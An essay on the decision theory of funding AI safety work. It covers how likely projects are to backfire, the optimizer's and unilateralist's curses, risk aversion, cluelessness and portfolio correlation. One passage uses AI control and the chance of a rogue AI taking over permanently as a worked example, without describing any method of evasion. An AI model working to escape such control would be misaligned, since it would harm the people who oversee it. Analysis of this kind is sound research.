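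Unlike AI safety estimates, medical trials compare randomly chosen groups of patients and measure what happens to them, so their errors should fall about equally on both sides of the truth. A naive estimate of p × B can never be negative, so it is too high whenever the true value is below zero. The formula for combining an estimate with a prior assumes this kind of bias has been removed. If half of the estimate of 3 is bias, the unbiased part is 1.5, which gives a posterior mean of 0.50 and a 29% chance of harm.

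### Choosing the project that looks best

When a funder picks the project with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, even if each project's estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, imagine three options that are all worth zero, each with an estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average overestimate is about 2.

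The problem is smaller when the options differ in true value, but it doesn't disappear quickly. If the true values are 1 apart, a person choosing among three options picks the best one 73% of the time, and the chosen option still falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave this shortfall as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figure after finding an error in a simulation.

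The statistician Andrew Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that choosing the project with the highest estimate may be sensible. The mistake is to believe the estimate. Its accuracy matters a great deal to a funder who can also keep the money. Suppose that ten projects each have a true value of −0.5 and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The best-looking project will appear to be worth about 1 on average, and there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten will look beneficial.

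Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to combine every estimate with a prior before comparing them. This can change the ranking as well as the values. With the earlier 40% prior, a project with an estimate of 3 and an error of 2 is worth 0.80, while one with an estimate of 1.5 and an error of 0.5 is worth 1.25. The second project also has less than a 1% chance of doing harm. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, tried a similar correction on medical trials and found that it removed nearly all the exaggeration. A funder who has made this adjustment with a reasonable prior doesn't need to subtract anything more for having chosen the top-ranked project.

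### Counting the same evidence twice

The posterior mean of 0.80 already includes the 18% chance of harm, since the harmful outcomes pulled the average down. Multiplying it by 1 − 2 × 0.18, or 0.64, to get 0.51 would count the harm twice. An estimate usually needs this discount only if no plausible inputs would have made it negative.

A different kind of double counting makes a project look too safe. Suppose that 40% of the projects that funders approved in the past were harmful. A funder's staff approve a new proposal in the usual way, and the funder lowers q from 40% to 25%. This counts the approval twice, because the 40% already describes projects that passed this review. With the approval rates used earlier, q must have been about 57% before the review and 40% after it.

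This mistake is easy to make in AI safety because the available figures mostly come from people talking about projects that somebody thought worth doing. Nearly all those projects have a sensible plan and well-meaning staff, so learning that a proposal has them too should hardly change q. Evidence that distinguishes one approved project from another can still change q, such as a test for capabilities externalities that most of the others never had.

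Something similar can happen when a reviewer reports a probability instead of an answer. If the reviewer also started from 40% and now says 25%, the funder should use 25%. Treating the reviewer's odds of 1 to 3 as a new likelihood ratio would lower q to 18%, because it would count the starting odds twice. It is safer to ask reviewers how strongly the evidence favors one conclusion over the other and leave the base rate to the funder.

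### When several funders judge the same project

The strength of an approval as evidence also depends on how many people could have given it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a group in which everyone wants to do good and any member can go ahead alone. The project then happens if the most optimistic member likes it, so the group acts more often than it should.

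Suppose a project's true value is −1, and ten funders each estimate it independently with a standard error of 1. A single funder has a 16% chance of getting a positive estimate. The chance that all ten estimates are negative is 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%, so there is an 82% chance that at least one funder approves the project. With 20 funders, that chance rises to 97%.

The mere fact that a project has found a funder is therefore very weak evidence. Suppose the project is worth either 1 or −1, and q starts at 40%. If only one funder has seen it and that funder approves, q falls to 11%. If ten have seen it and all anyone knows is that at least one approved, q falls only to 35%, because a bad project would probably have found a supporter too. A funder who learns that the other nine all said no should conclude that the project is almost certainly harmful, if they judged it independently and were answering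 the same question.

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the published version of the paper, recommends a norm that discourages people from acting alone in these situations. It is less clear how strict the norm should be. Requiring all ten funders to approve would block 82% of projects whose true value was 1. Requiring six to approve would block almost none of those projects and let through only about 0.2% of the projects worth −1. Real funders read the same reports and talk to the same people, so their errors are not independent, and a majority vote would work less well than in this calculation.

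*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against the norm, noting that the norm's proposers concede that history does not clearly support it. People who went ahead when everyone else disapproved have sometimes been right. A funder can get much of the norm's benefit without giving anyone a veto by asking applicants which other funders have considered the project, then asking those funders why they declined. If they declined because they had run out of money, q should not change. If three of them independently say that the work would mainly help companies release stronger models sooner, q should go up.

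## Deciding how sure of a positive sign one must be

A funder who has settled on values or ranges for q and r for a project still has to decide how strong the case for funding it must be. Some people would fund any project with a positive expected value. Others want to be fairly sure of helping, or would refuse any project that might do more harm than good on some reasonable estimate. People with these different standards can reach different decisions about the same project.

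### Four requirements applied to one project

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 20%, q is 45%, r is 0.55 and B is 100. The project then has an 11% chance of gaining 100 units, a 9% chance of losing 55 and an 80% chance of having no effect. A safer version with the same p, r and B but a q of 10% has an 18% chance of gaining 100 units and a 2% chance of losing 55.

| Requirement | Riskier version (q = 45%) | Safer version (q = 10%) |
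|---|---|---|
| Positive expected value | 6 units, passes | 17 units, passes |
| At least a 60% chance of helping, given an effect | 55%, fails | 90%, passes |
| Positive value under risk aversion (k = 1.5, explained below) | −3.6 units, fails | 6 units, passes |
| Positive value for every reasonable q and r | −10 to 11 units, fails | 8 to 18.5 units, passes |

For the last requirement, the funder replaces each single input with a range. If q for the riskier version could be between 30% and 50%, and r between 0.5 and 2, the discount factor D is between −0.5 and 0.55. For the safer version, with q between 5% and 20% and the same range for r, D is between 0.4 and 0.93. D falls whenever q or r rises, so the funder only has to calculate it with both inputs at their lowest and with both at their highest.

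Expected value is the most lenient of the four here. With r at 0.55, it favours the project at any q below about 65%.

A minimum probability of helping is easy to explain to a board, but it doesn't account for how large the harm would be. A project with a 90% chance of helping and a harm ten times the size of the benefit passes easily, although its D is −0.1. Requiring a 60% chance of helping gives the same answers as expected value only if r is exactly 1.5. If r is lower, the funder will turn down some good projects, and if it is higher, the funder will accept some bad ones. A 75% minimum would rule out nearly all work aimed at the long-term future if the Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker's ceiling of 60–70% is right.

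A project meets the fourth requirement only if the highest reasonable q is below 1/(1 + r), using the highest reasonable r. The starting ranges suggested earlier for an ordinary research project were 0.2 to 0.5 for q and 0.3 to 1.5 for r. These give a D of 0.74 to −0.25, so no project can pass on those ranges alone. To pass, it would need evidence about the particular project that brings the top of the range for q below 0.4 or shows that large backfires are very unlikely. A funder who widens the ranges out of modesty will reject more projects, including good ones.

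### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, also by Laura Duffy, opens with a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second option has the higher expected value, 12 lives against 9.9, but many people would choose the first because the second will almost certainly save nobody. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rank-dependent theory that allows for this preference, in which the weight of each outcome depends on its rank from worst to best.

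To see how it works, start from the worst outcome and add up the possible improvements. The riskier project is certain to do at least as well as losing 55 units. It has a 91% chance of avoiding that loss, which is an improvement of 55, and an 11% chance of gaining 100 more. Its expected value is therefore −55 + 0.91 × 55 + 0.11 × 100, or about 6 units. A risk-averse person shrinks each of these probabilities of doing at least this well. One way is to raise them to a power k greater than 1:

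risk-weighted value = −55 + 55 × 0.91ᵏ + 100 × 0.11ᵏ.

| k | Riskier version (q = 45%) | Safer version (q = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no risk aversion) | 6.1 | 16.9 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| 1.3 | −0.7 | 9.3 |
| 1.5 | −3.6 | 6.0 |
| 2 | −8.2 | 1.1 |

The riskier version becomes worse than doing nothing at a k of about 1.26, and the safer one at about 2.2. At k = 1.3, the 11% chance of success counts as less than 6%, while the 9% chance of harm counts as more than 11%.

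A k of 1.26 is mild risk aversion. Someone with no risk aversion would be indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000, while someone with a k of 1.26 would want the chance to be at least 2.6%. Plenty of people would want a higher chance than that, and they would all turn down the riskier project.

### How much risk aversion safety projects can withstand

Duffy's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities applied this calculation to the difference made by each of the twelve hypothetical projects mentioned earlier. This is called difference-making risk aversion, which means giving extra weight to outcomes in which one's own action achieves nothing or does harm. Every project with a 45% chance of being harmful if it had any effect became worse than doing nothing under slight aversion of this kind. Those with a 10% chance remained better than doing nothing under small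 to moderate aversion.

The projects are so fragile partly because these models count a project as making a difference only if it actually prevents or causes a catastrophe, and a $100 million project rarely does either. Suppose a success lowers existential risk by 0.002 percentage points, which is within Duffy's range for scenarios 3 and 4, and a backfire raises it by about a third as much. Scenario 3, with its 45% chance of harm, then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1 in 350,000 chance of causing one. Raising such a small chance of success to even a slightly higher power shrinks it sharply, so the project's value reaches zero at a k of only about 1.1. For scenario 4, which has a 10% chance of harm, the value reaches zero at about 1.27.

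Duffy's detailed results support the finding about the riskier projects more firmly than the one about the safer ones. Under low risk aversion in the rank-dependent model, the three plausible projects with a 10% chance of harm scored about 2, 0 and −16 units per $1,000. Oddly, the project that removes the most risk scored lowest, which may be due to random variation in the simulation. Under a second model, which weights bad outcomes by their size instead of their rank, the same three projects scored about 32, 63 and 100. So whether the safer projects remain worthwhile under low risk aversion depends on the model. A person with a k of about 1.3 would need at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people to prefer it to saving 10 for certain. In Duffy's companion report, such a person would fund none of the existential risk projects considered.

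Someone might instead count a lower probability of catastrophe as a difference in itself, whether or not a catastrophe would have happened. Duffy modelled this too, giving extra weight to the possibility that the project raises the risk. Three projects with a 45% chance of harm but a 90% chance of having some effect now kept a positive value at both levels of aversion. Most of those with the same chance of harm but only a 20% chance of an effect had a negative value at the higher level. A funder who finds a project too risky should therefore check which of these two meanings of "making a difference" they are using, because the answer may depend on it.

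Risk aversion can also apply to the state of the world instead of to one's own contribution. Duffy applied Buchak's theory this way, in its standard form, and it made existential risk work look better relative to other causes. To see why, suppose humanity has a 90% chance of survival, and let each unit of B be a hundredth of a percentage point of that chance. The riskier project then raises the chance of survival by one point if it succeeds and lowers it by 0.55 if it backfires, so the overall chance becomes 90.06%. If survival is worth 1 and extinction 0, the risk-weighted value of the future is the chance of survival raised to the power k, which goes up whenever the chance of survival does, whatever k is. At k = 2, the gain is 1.8 times as large as it would be without risk aversion.

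That result assumes that survival is always better than extinction. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, discusses an argument that risk aversion on behalf of future people makes preventing extinction less desirable, because continued survival also carries large risks. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and survival has a 75% chance of leading to a good future worth 1 and a 25% chance of leading to a terrible one worth −1. The expected value of survival is 0.5, but at k = 3 its risk-weighted value is −0.16, which is worse than extinction. Being cautious about the state of the world therefore doesn't always favour safety work.

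### Whether one's own record should matter

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) objects that difference-making risk aversion is not really concern for others, because a benevolent person prefers one act to another if and only if the first is better for the world. In the paper's example, a man named Jon can join a rescue after a landslide. If the landslide is mild, Jon will save two people and one will die. If it is severe, he will save six and fourteen will die. Someone who always prefers to make the larger difference would hope for the severe landslide.

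Jon can't choose how bad the landslide is, so the preference does no harm in his case, but it can do harm under uncertainty. Greaves and colleagues show that difference-making risk aversion can violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some.

For example, one safety plan might work only if powerful AI arrives slowly, and another only if it arrives quickly. Both speeds are equally likely, and there is money for only one plan. The first plan is already under way and is worth 10 units if it works, while the second would be worth 11. Switching replaces an even chance of 10 with an even chance of 11, so anyone who cares only about the state of the world should switch. But switching makes the world either 11 units better or 10 units worse than it would have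 been. At k = 1.1, that gamble has a value of about −0.2, so a person averse to making a negative difference would keep the worse plan.

Greaves and colleagues also show that such preferences can be collectively self-defeating. Suppose that 1,000 funders each consider a different project like the riskier one in the first table, and that the results are independent. At k = 1.3, all of them refuse, and each avoids a 9% chance of having done harm. If all had accepted, they would together have gained about 6,000 units in expectation, with almost no chance of an overall loss.

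Another difficulty is deciding what counts as doing nothing. Greaves and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that there is a clear baseline, but in practice there may be several. At k = 1.3, a funder would refuse to start the riskier project, since its value is −0.7 units. But if the project were already running and the funder took its continuation as the baseline, stopping it would have a value of about −12, so the same funder would refuse to stop it.

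One reply is to measure the difference another way. In *Better difference-making views*, Michael St Jules (2024) suggests comparing the best outcome of one option with the best outcome of the other, and so on down to the worst. In the example of the two safety plans, switching then gains either 1 unit or nothing, and the objection disappears. St Jules also considers treating each available option as a possible baseline, rather than always using inaction. Most views of that kind let the choice between two options depend on whether a third is available, and they could support risky bets even more strongly than expected value does, which is the opposite of what a cautious funder wanted.

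One can also accept that the preference does not express benevolence and still defend it. Many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and a funder who speeds up a catastrophe has wronged its victims in a way that a funder who did nothing has not. People may also reasonably want their own lives to have done some good. Greaves and colleagues leave room for this defence, since they conclude only that such preferences can't express benevolence and don't claim that benevolence is all that matters morally.

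The objection is persuasive for a funder whose stated aim is to make the future go better. Risk aversion then has one remaining practical use, as a rough correction for estimates that seem too optimistic. But someone who suspects that a proposal understates the danger can raise q or r instead, and other people can check those more easily than a value of k.

### Effects that nobody has thought of

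All these requirements need a number for q and r, or at least a range narrow enough to use. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that nobody can supply one for the total consequences of an act. DiGiovanni's June 2026 summary of the argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another for the sake of its overall effects on everyone, a person needs some reason to expect that it has the higher expected value, as an ideal version of that person would calculate it with every possible consequence in view.
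2. If the person's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no good reason to expect that either act has the higher value, or that the two are equal.
3. People's understanding of the total consequences of their acts is in fact that coarse.

It follows that no act is preferable to any other on these grounds. Other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion, are unaffected.

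The third premise rests mainly on what DiGiovanni calls unawareness. Some possible consequences have never occurred to anyone, and people can picture others only vaguely. For example, "AI takes over" covers a huge number of different futures, some far worse than others. DiGiovanni therefore replaces the single probability for each outcome with a set of probability assignments that the evidence does not rule out, which philosophers call imprecise probability. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, holds that one strategy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every assignment in the set.

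The essay's main example is AI control, which is work on preventing AI systems from doing damage even if they have harmful goals. Suppose this work lowers the chance of a permanent takeover by rogue AI by two percentage points and raises the chance of a future run by benevolent humans by one point. Most of the remaining probability goes to outcomes that the example values at zero. If the rogue AI future is worth 0.7 on some scale and the benevolent human one is worth 2, the work has a net value of 0.0058. If the human future is worth only 0.2, perhaps because people settle their values without much reflection, the net value is -0.0122. DiGiovanni describes the inputs as wild guesses, which is part of the argument. The control work in this example does what it set out to do and still might be harmful, so technical success wouldn't settle the sign of its value.

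The claim is that honest ranges for q and r over the very long run are so wide that D is positive at one end and negative at the other, with no good reason to favour any point in between. This differs from a tie, where adding one unit to either option would make it the better choice. If a project is worth anywhere from −10 to 11 units, adding one unit makes the range −9 to 12, and the project still can't be called better or worse than nothing.

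DiGiovanni argues that being unable to tell whether unknown effects are good or bad is no reason to assume that both are equally likely and so cancel out. Newly discovered considerations are also evidence about undiscovered ones. Someone who learns of an unexpected way for safety work to backfire may have reason to expect more, but it is unclear how many more. People are also more likely to notice possibilities that interest them or that their friends talk about, so the ones they know of are not a representative sample.

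The argument is least convincing for effects over the next few decades. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their judgement when they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar situations. AI safety work only partly meets these conditions, but people can investigate a project's nearer-term results. A range of 0.2 to 0.5 for q over that period is wide but still rules out many values.

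### The search for a clear reversal

If unknown considerations often reverse the sign of a project, history should contain examples. Ben opened a 2026 online discussion, *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip*, by asking for a case in which people were confident that something was good, learned of a new consideration, and became confident that it was bad. He rejected one of DiGiovanni's examples, early efforts to raise awareness of the risks from advanced AI, because he guessed that most of the people involved had thought from the start that those efforts might do harm.

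DiGiovanni answered that the standard was too high. If people are very unsure of a project's value but think it positive on balance, and a new consideration leaves them just as unsure but thinking it negative, their first verdict was still fragile. He added that people who care about the far future rarely start with narrow estimates, so clear reversals will be scarce in that area even if the argument is right.

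He did offer one candidate that might meet the original bar. Many people who cared about animals thought it was clearly good to persuade others to eat less beef. Then they realised that people might eat chicken or fish instead, which would make many more animals suffer for the same amount of meat.

Ben replied that he had come across the point about small animals in a 2007 post, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named the danger of drawing attention to a hazard in 2011. In both cases people knew of the problem but may have misjudged its size. He also thought that discussions of how to do the most good had changed less since 2016 than one would expect if the argument were right. People had become more precise about familiar considerations and had found few new ones. DiGiovanni responded that people had known of these dangers only in broad terms, and had given them too little weight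 because they didn't know specifically how the harm would come about.

The problem with this defence is that if every underestimated danger counts as a case of unawareness, it is hard to say what evidence could count against the argument. Ordinary overconfidence would also explain these cases, and the remedy for overconfidence is to raise q.

Another participant suggested the older example of gunpowder, which came out of a search for eternal life. Ben mentioned a similar example from Greaves and MacAskill, which DiGiovanni had cited: people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future might have tried to spread Christianity by force, never having considered the value of science. Ben found such cases less compelling than they first appear, because research on the persistence of historical events generally finds weaker effects than people imagine. He conceded that failing to find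 past reversals does not rule out future ones.

For a funder, the exchange is mildly reassuring about the next few decades, because the ways safety work might backfire are mostly known and the main uncertainty is how common and how large the harms are. It is much less reassuring about the distant future, where a project could do more harm than good without anyone being able to notice.

### Choosing when neither option is favoured

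Suppose a funder's range for D includes zero and the funder has no way to weight the values in it. The usual rule for such cases is maximality, which permits any option unless some alternative is better under every probability assignment the funder accepts. The funder may then either fund the project or refuse. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that this rule is plausible, and that the rule and our ignorance of indirect effects together conflict with many of the rankings of causes that effective altruists have proposed. Mogensen concludes that nobody has a compelling decision theory that both supports a focus on the long term and takes the depth of our uncertainty seriously.

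Maximality is more permissive than the fourth requirement in the first table. A funder who acts only when a project is positive under every reasonable q and r treats inaction as the safe choice. Under maximality, the funder treats inaction like any other option. A project that is certain to gain 1 unit is better than doing nothing, but it isn't better than a project worth anywhere from −10 to 11, and the funder may choose either project.

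The rule has some awkward consequences, several of which came up in an August 2026 competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, gave first prize to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argued that some acts are better than others even on DiGiovanni's terms. Suppose that one project would centralise control of AI and another would spread it out. Under one probability assignment the first is worth 10 and the second −8, and under the other the values are reversed. Each project is therefore worse than doing nothing under one of the assignments. But choosing between them by coin toss has an expected value of 1 under both, so it is better than doing nothing.

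One of the judges called this a neat argument but gave it little weight in practice. An option can be best under one assignment and terrible under another. In the judge's example, some assignments might favour continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company, while others favour leaving to campaign for a pause.

Magnus Vinding objected that maximality is too sensitive to outliers. If 999 assignments out of 1,000 favour a project and one does not, the rule gives the same answer as if they were evenly split. Vinding proposed a graded measure, the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges divided by the sum of their half-widths. A score above 1 means the ranges don't overlap. A project worth −10 to 11 units has a midpoint of 0.5 and a half-width of 10.5, so its score against doing nothing is about 0.05. The safer version, worth 8 to 18.5 units, scores about 2.5.

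This measure separates strong cases from weak ones, but it depends on knowing where the ranges end. If the highest reasonable q for the riskier project were 52% instead of 50%, its range would be −11.2 to 11 and its score would become slightly negative. DiGiovanni similarly objects that the degree of support may be too vague to have a definite sign. This problem is serious for scores near zero but minor for scores like 2.5.

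The judges said in *Results* that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. That is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because two of the three judges were DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who had written with him on the subject.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to recover some guidance, starts from the common-sense idea that people should set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. In the bottom-up version, the decision-maker considers each possible beneficiary separately and ignores those for whom the effect has no clear sign. In the top-down version, the decision-maker looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the overall effect is clear and does what is best for them.

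A project to stop criminals using AI for fraud illustrates the bottom-up approach. It would probably benefit identifiable people over the next few years, but its effect on any particular person in the distant future is unknown. Bracketing then favours the project because of the fraud it would prevent. Kollin and colleagues conclude that the method generally favours work with near-term benefits over work meant to improve the long-term future.

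Both versions can produce circular rankings, in which A is better than B, B is better than C and C is better than A. The bottom-up version can also recommend an option that turns out worse than another whatever happens. DiGiovanni, another of the paper's authors, doubts that bracketing will give much guidance if the beneficiaries are people at particular moments, which he finds a more natural unit than whole lives. A donation for bed nets would then clearly help some possible people in the far future and clearly harm others, and nobody knows how to weigh the two groups against each other, so bracketing would not remove the unknown effects it was supposed to remove.

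### The case for a single best guess

The alternative is to act on the most reasonable values of q and r, even if that feels uncomfortable. If every value in the ranges for the riskier project is equally likely, and q and r are independent, then q averages 40% and r averages 1.25, so D is 0.1 and the project is worth 2 units. The funder should support it unless the money would do more good elsewhere.

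Supporters of this approach point out that people have to choose something. Nate Soares compares the situation to being forced at gunpoint to name a number, where one should give the best guess one can. DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose doesn't show that one option is better for the world. That is true, but it doesn't help the person choosing, who may reasonably prefer a weak reason to none.

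Gregory Lewis, who defends precise probabilities, expects careful thinking to give somewhat useful guesses about which acts are better, because similar thinking lets forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions. DiGiovanni doubts that success over a few years carries over to effects on the whole future, for which nobody has ever checked a forecast. The two are partly talking about different timescales. Forecasting records are relevant to whether a project will help over the next few decades, but they provide little evidence about q over billions of years.

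Some also argue that people who refuse to compare options can be exploited. Suppose a funder regards projects X and Y as incomparable, even if X comes with a small bonus. The funder could swap X and the bonus for Y, then swap Y for X alone. Each swap seems permissible, but together they leave the funder with X and without the bonus. DiGiovanni answers that this happens only if the funder ignores earlier choices when making each new one. A funder who remembers having had the bonus can decline the second swap. The argument therefore shows that such a funder needs to plan ahead, but not that the funder needs a single probability.

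Nobody has given a principled account of where best guesses stop being trustworthy. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, another competition entry, raises this objection to DiGiovanni, who accepts best guesses in ordinary decisions but rejects them for total consequences. A best guess is easiest to defend for the next few decades, where the ranges are narrower and later evidence can correct them. If harms and benefits are equally large, and later events are at least slightly more likely to preserve a project's effect than to reverse it, the long-run sign will be the same as the near-term one.

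In that case, someone who uses a best guess and someone who brackets the distant future will often agree about whether a safety project is worth funding at all. They may still disagree about its priority, because the person using a best guess can credit the project with a small share of the value of an enormous future, while the other has to compare it with bed nets by its effects on people alive now and soon after.

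## Judging a portfolio of projects

Few funders back only one project. Someone who can't be confident that any single grant will help may still expect a hundred grants to do good on balance. The Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker who doubted that any one action had more than a 60–70% chance of being net positive suggested a simple way to check whether that expectation is reasonable. (The fund has since closed, and EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* names the Transformative AI Fund as its replacement.)

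### Projects as coin flips

The grantmaker's model treats each project as a coin toss that gains 1 unit on heads and loses 1 on tails, with heads slightly more likely. Someone who makes many tosses will almost certainly come out ahead, as long as the tosses are independent and about the same size. For a real portfolio, the grantmaker therefore asked how many projects there are, whether one outweighs the rest, and how strongly their results are correlated.

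Suppose a funder backs 100 projects, each with a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. The expected value is 0.2 units per project, or 20 in total. If the results are independent, the total has a standard deviation of about 9.8 and only about a 2% chance of being negative. The funder can then be about 97% sure that the portfolio does good overall, despite being only 60% sure of each project.

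Correlation weakens this conclusion. The correlation ρ is 0 if one project's result gives no information about another's, and 1 if all the projects succeed or fail together. For n projects with the same correlation between every pair,

mean of the total = 0.2n

variance of the total = 0.96n[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If ρ is 0.2, the average total for 100 projects is still 20 units, but the standard deviation rises to about 45 and the chance of a negative total to about one third. The table gives the chance of a negative total for other values, using a normal approximation.

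| Correlation | 100 projects | 1,000 projects | Lowest possible with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 32% | 32% |

At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred projects reduce the risk only about as much as five independent ones would, and adding 900 more makes almost no difference.

Suppose all 100 projects rest on one assumption about AI, which has a two-in-three chance of being right. If it is right, each project has a 75.5% chance of helping, and if it is wrong, 29%. The overall chance is still 60%, and the correlation between projects is 0.2. The total is about +51 units if the assumption is right and −42 if it is wrong. The set therefore does net harm about one time in three, and funding more projects of the same kind doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true.

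The approximation can also be too optimistic. Suppose the assumption had only an even chance of being right, and each project had an 82% chance of helping if it was right and a 38% chance if it was wrong. The average and the correlation would be about the same as before, but the chance of net harm would be about 50%. A funder therefore needs to know what the projects have in common as well as how correlated they are.

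### When there are few tosses

Grantmakers may look at more than 100 proposals a year, but most safety projects probably change nothing. With p at 0.2, as in the running example, 100 grants amount to only about 20 tosses. Even if the tosses are independent, the chance of a negative total is about 16%, and the funder would need 500 grants to bring that chance back down to 2%. The grantmaker added that people may die, or AI may transform the world, before they have made enough tosses for the average to matter.

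The grantmaker suggested that someone whose career is a single large bet could think like a voter. One vote rarely decides anything, but many people who each take on a slightly favourable research project may achieve something together. This works less well if they all think alike, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

### One project that outweighs the rest

Suppose the funder adds one more project to the 100 independent ones. It has a 95% chance of gaining 10 units and a 5% chance of losing 150. That loss would be larger than the combined gain from the other 100 projects if they all succeeded. The new project's expected value is 2 units, so the portfolio's expected total rises from 20 to 22.

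The extra project also raises the chance of an overall loss from about 2% to 5%, and the average loss, when there is one, from about 5 units to almost 130. It would take 750 of the ordinary projects to gain 150 units on average.

One of the grantmaker's examples of a possible large harm was the founding of the AI company DeepMind by people concerned about safety. Yudkowsky had introduced two of its founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first funder. If DeepMind's main effect was to bring dangerous AI closer, that introduction may have done more harm than many later grants did good. The grantmaker saw a strong case either way on whether people with similar views had done net good so far.

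The grantmaker guessed that a funder gets a fair number of tosses, that one or a few of them quite likely dominate, and that the correlation between them is high but not very close to 1. If those guesses are right, a funder can be somewhat more confident in a portfolio than in a single project, but still far from 97% sure.

### Where correlation comes from

Projects can look varied and still depend on the same theory of how AI will develop, so they can turn out harmful together. Recruiting people into AI safety, for example, could help through research, policy work or jobs at AI companies, but nearly all these routes could do harm if recruits mostly end up making AI more capable. Similarly, if faster AI progress is dangerous, every project that makes AI products easier to sell has the same flaw, whatever its subject. Over the very long run, all work on keeping AI under human control would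 turn out harmful if humans proved to be worse rulers than AI.

Projects may also share a funder. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that AI safety depends too heavily on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which it says gives at least ten times as much as almost any other funder. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that in 2025 Coefficient Giving donated $400 million to AI safety through 226 grants, while Longview Philanthropy donated $60 million. It forecasts a smaller ratio in 2026, with $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $350 million from Longview, plus $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Manifund, the funding platform that publishes the bulletin, says the numbers are often best guesses. If one team chose all 226 grants using similar assumptions, a mistake in them could affect many of the grants.

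New donors could reduce this problem or worsen it. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the company's November share offering price. Much of that may go to other causes. The amount that reaches AI safety will depend on one AI company's share price, and the donors may have similar views about how AI should develop.

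A funder can estimate the correlation between two similar projects by asking how likely the second would be to do harm if the first had done harm. If q is the same for both,

ρ = (answer − q)/(1 − q).

With q at 40%, an answer of 43% implies a correlation of 0.05, and an answer of 52% implies 0.2. A correlation that seems modest is therefore enough to remove most of the reduction in risk that comes from having many projects.

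### When a funder can ignore correlation

Correlation between projects doesn't affect their total expected value. A hundred projects with an expected value of 0.2 units each have a total expected value of 20 units, whether they succeed and fail independently or together. A risk-neutral funder, who cares only about expected value, therefore has no reason to accept worse projects for the sake of variety. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* similarly argues that someone who can assign probabilities, and who sets aside diminishing returns, should put everything into the cause with the highest expected value.

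Snowden (2019) argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that donors should reject risk aversion when choosing on behalf of others, though they may have other reasons to split their money in realistic cases. Diminishing returns are one such reason. If the best research group can't use another million dollars well, the money should go to another group, even if that group works from the same assumptions.

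Correlation does matter to a risk-neutral funder who can learn from early results. At a correlation of 0.2, discovering that one project did harm raises the chance that the next will do harm from 40% to 52%. If the projects were independent, the chance would stay at 40%. At 52%, the next project has an expected loss of 0.04 units instead of an expected gain of 0.2, and the funder can cancel it. A funder who pays for all 100 projects at once doesn't have that option.

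*Most donors get risk wrong*, by a donation adviser, recommends spreading grants more widely while taking more risk on each one. This would suit a donor with many grants that succeed or fail independently, but a donor whose grants all rely on the same view of AI could follow the advice and still have a large chance of doing net harm.

### Spreading money across opposed views

A funder who requires a positive expected value on every reasonable view has a stronger reason to diversify. Coefficient Giving calls its version worldview diversification. It puts substantial resources behind several worldviews, which are sets of moral and factual assumptions, though not necessarily equally.

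Elliott Thornley's example of a coin toss between centralising and spreading control of AI shows how this can help. Each project is worth 10 units on the view that favours it and −8 on the other. If the funder instead divides the money equally between the two projects, and half the money has half the effect, the result is worth 1 unit on both views and doesn't depend on a coin toss.

More generally, suppose project A gains a units on one view and loses b on the other, while project B loses c on the first view and gains d on the second. Some split has a positive value on both views if

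a × d > b × c.

In Thornley's example, 100 is more than 64, so splitting the money can have positive value on both views, but only if each project gets between 44% and 56%. If the losses were 4 instead of 8, any share between 29% and 71% would work. If they were 10, no split would work.

Michael St Jules argued for judging whole portfolios this way in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* (2020). His example combines three projects, each of which might harm people, farmed animals or wild animals, in a mixture that benefits all three groups even under the worst assumptions. A commenter objected that if the effects on the three groups can be added together, at least one of the projects must by itself be better than doing nothing. The funder could then support that project alone.

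St Jules agreed that this was true of his example, in which the uncertainties are independent, but gave a different case. Two projects are each worth between −1 and 2 units, so either could do net harm alone, but their values always add up to 1. He thought such exact offsetting unrealistic and wondered whether the range of possible values for a set of real projects could at least be entirely positive.

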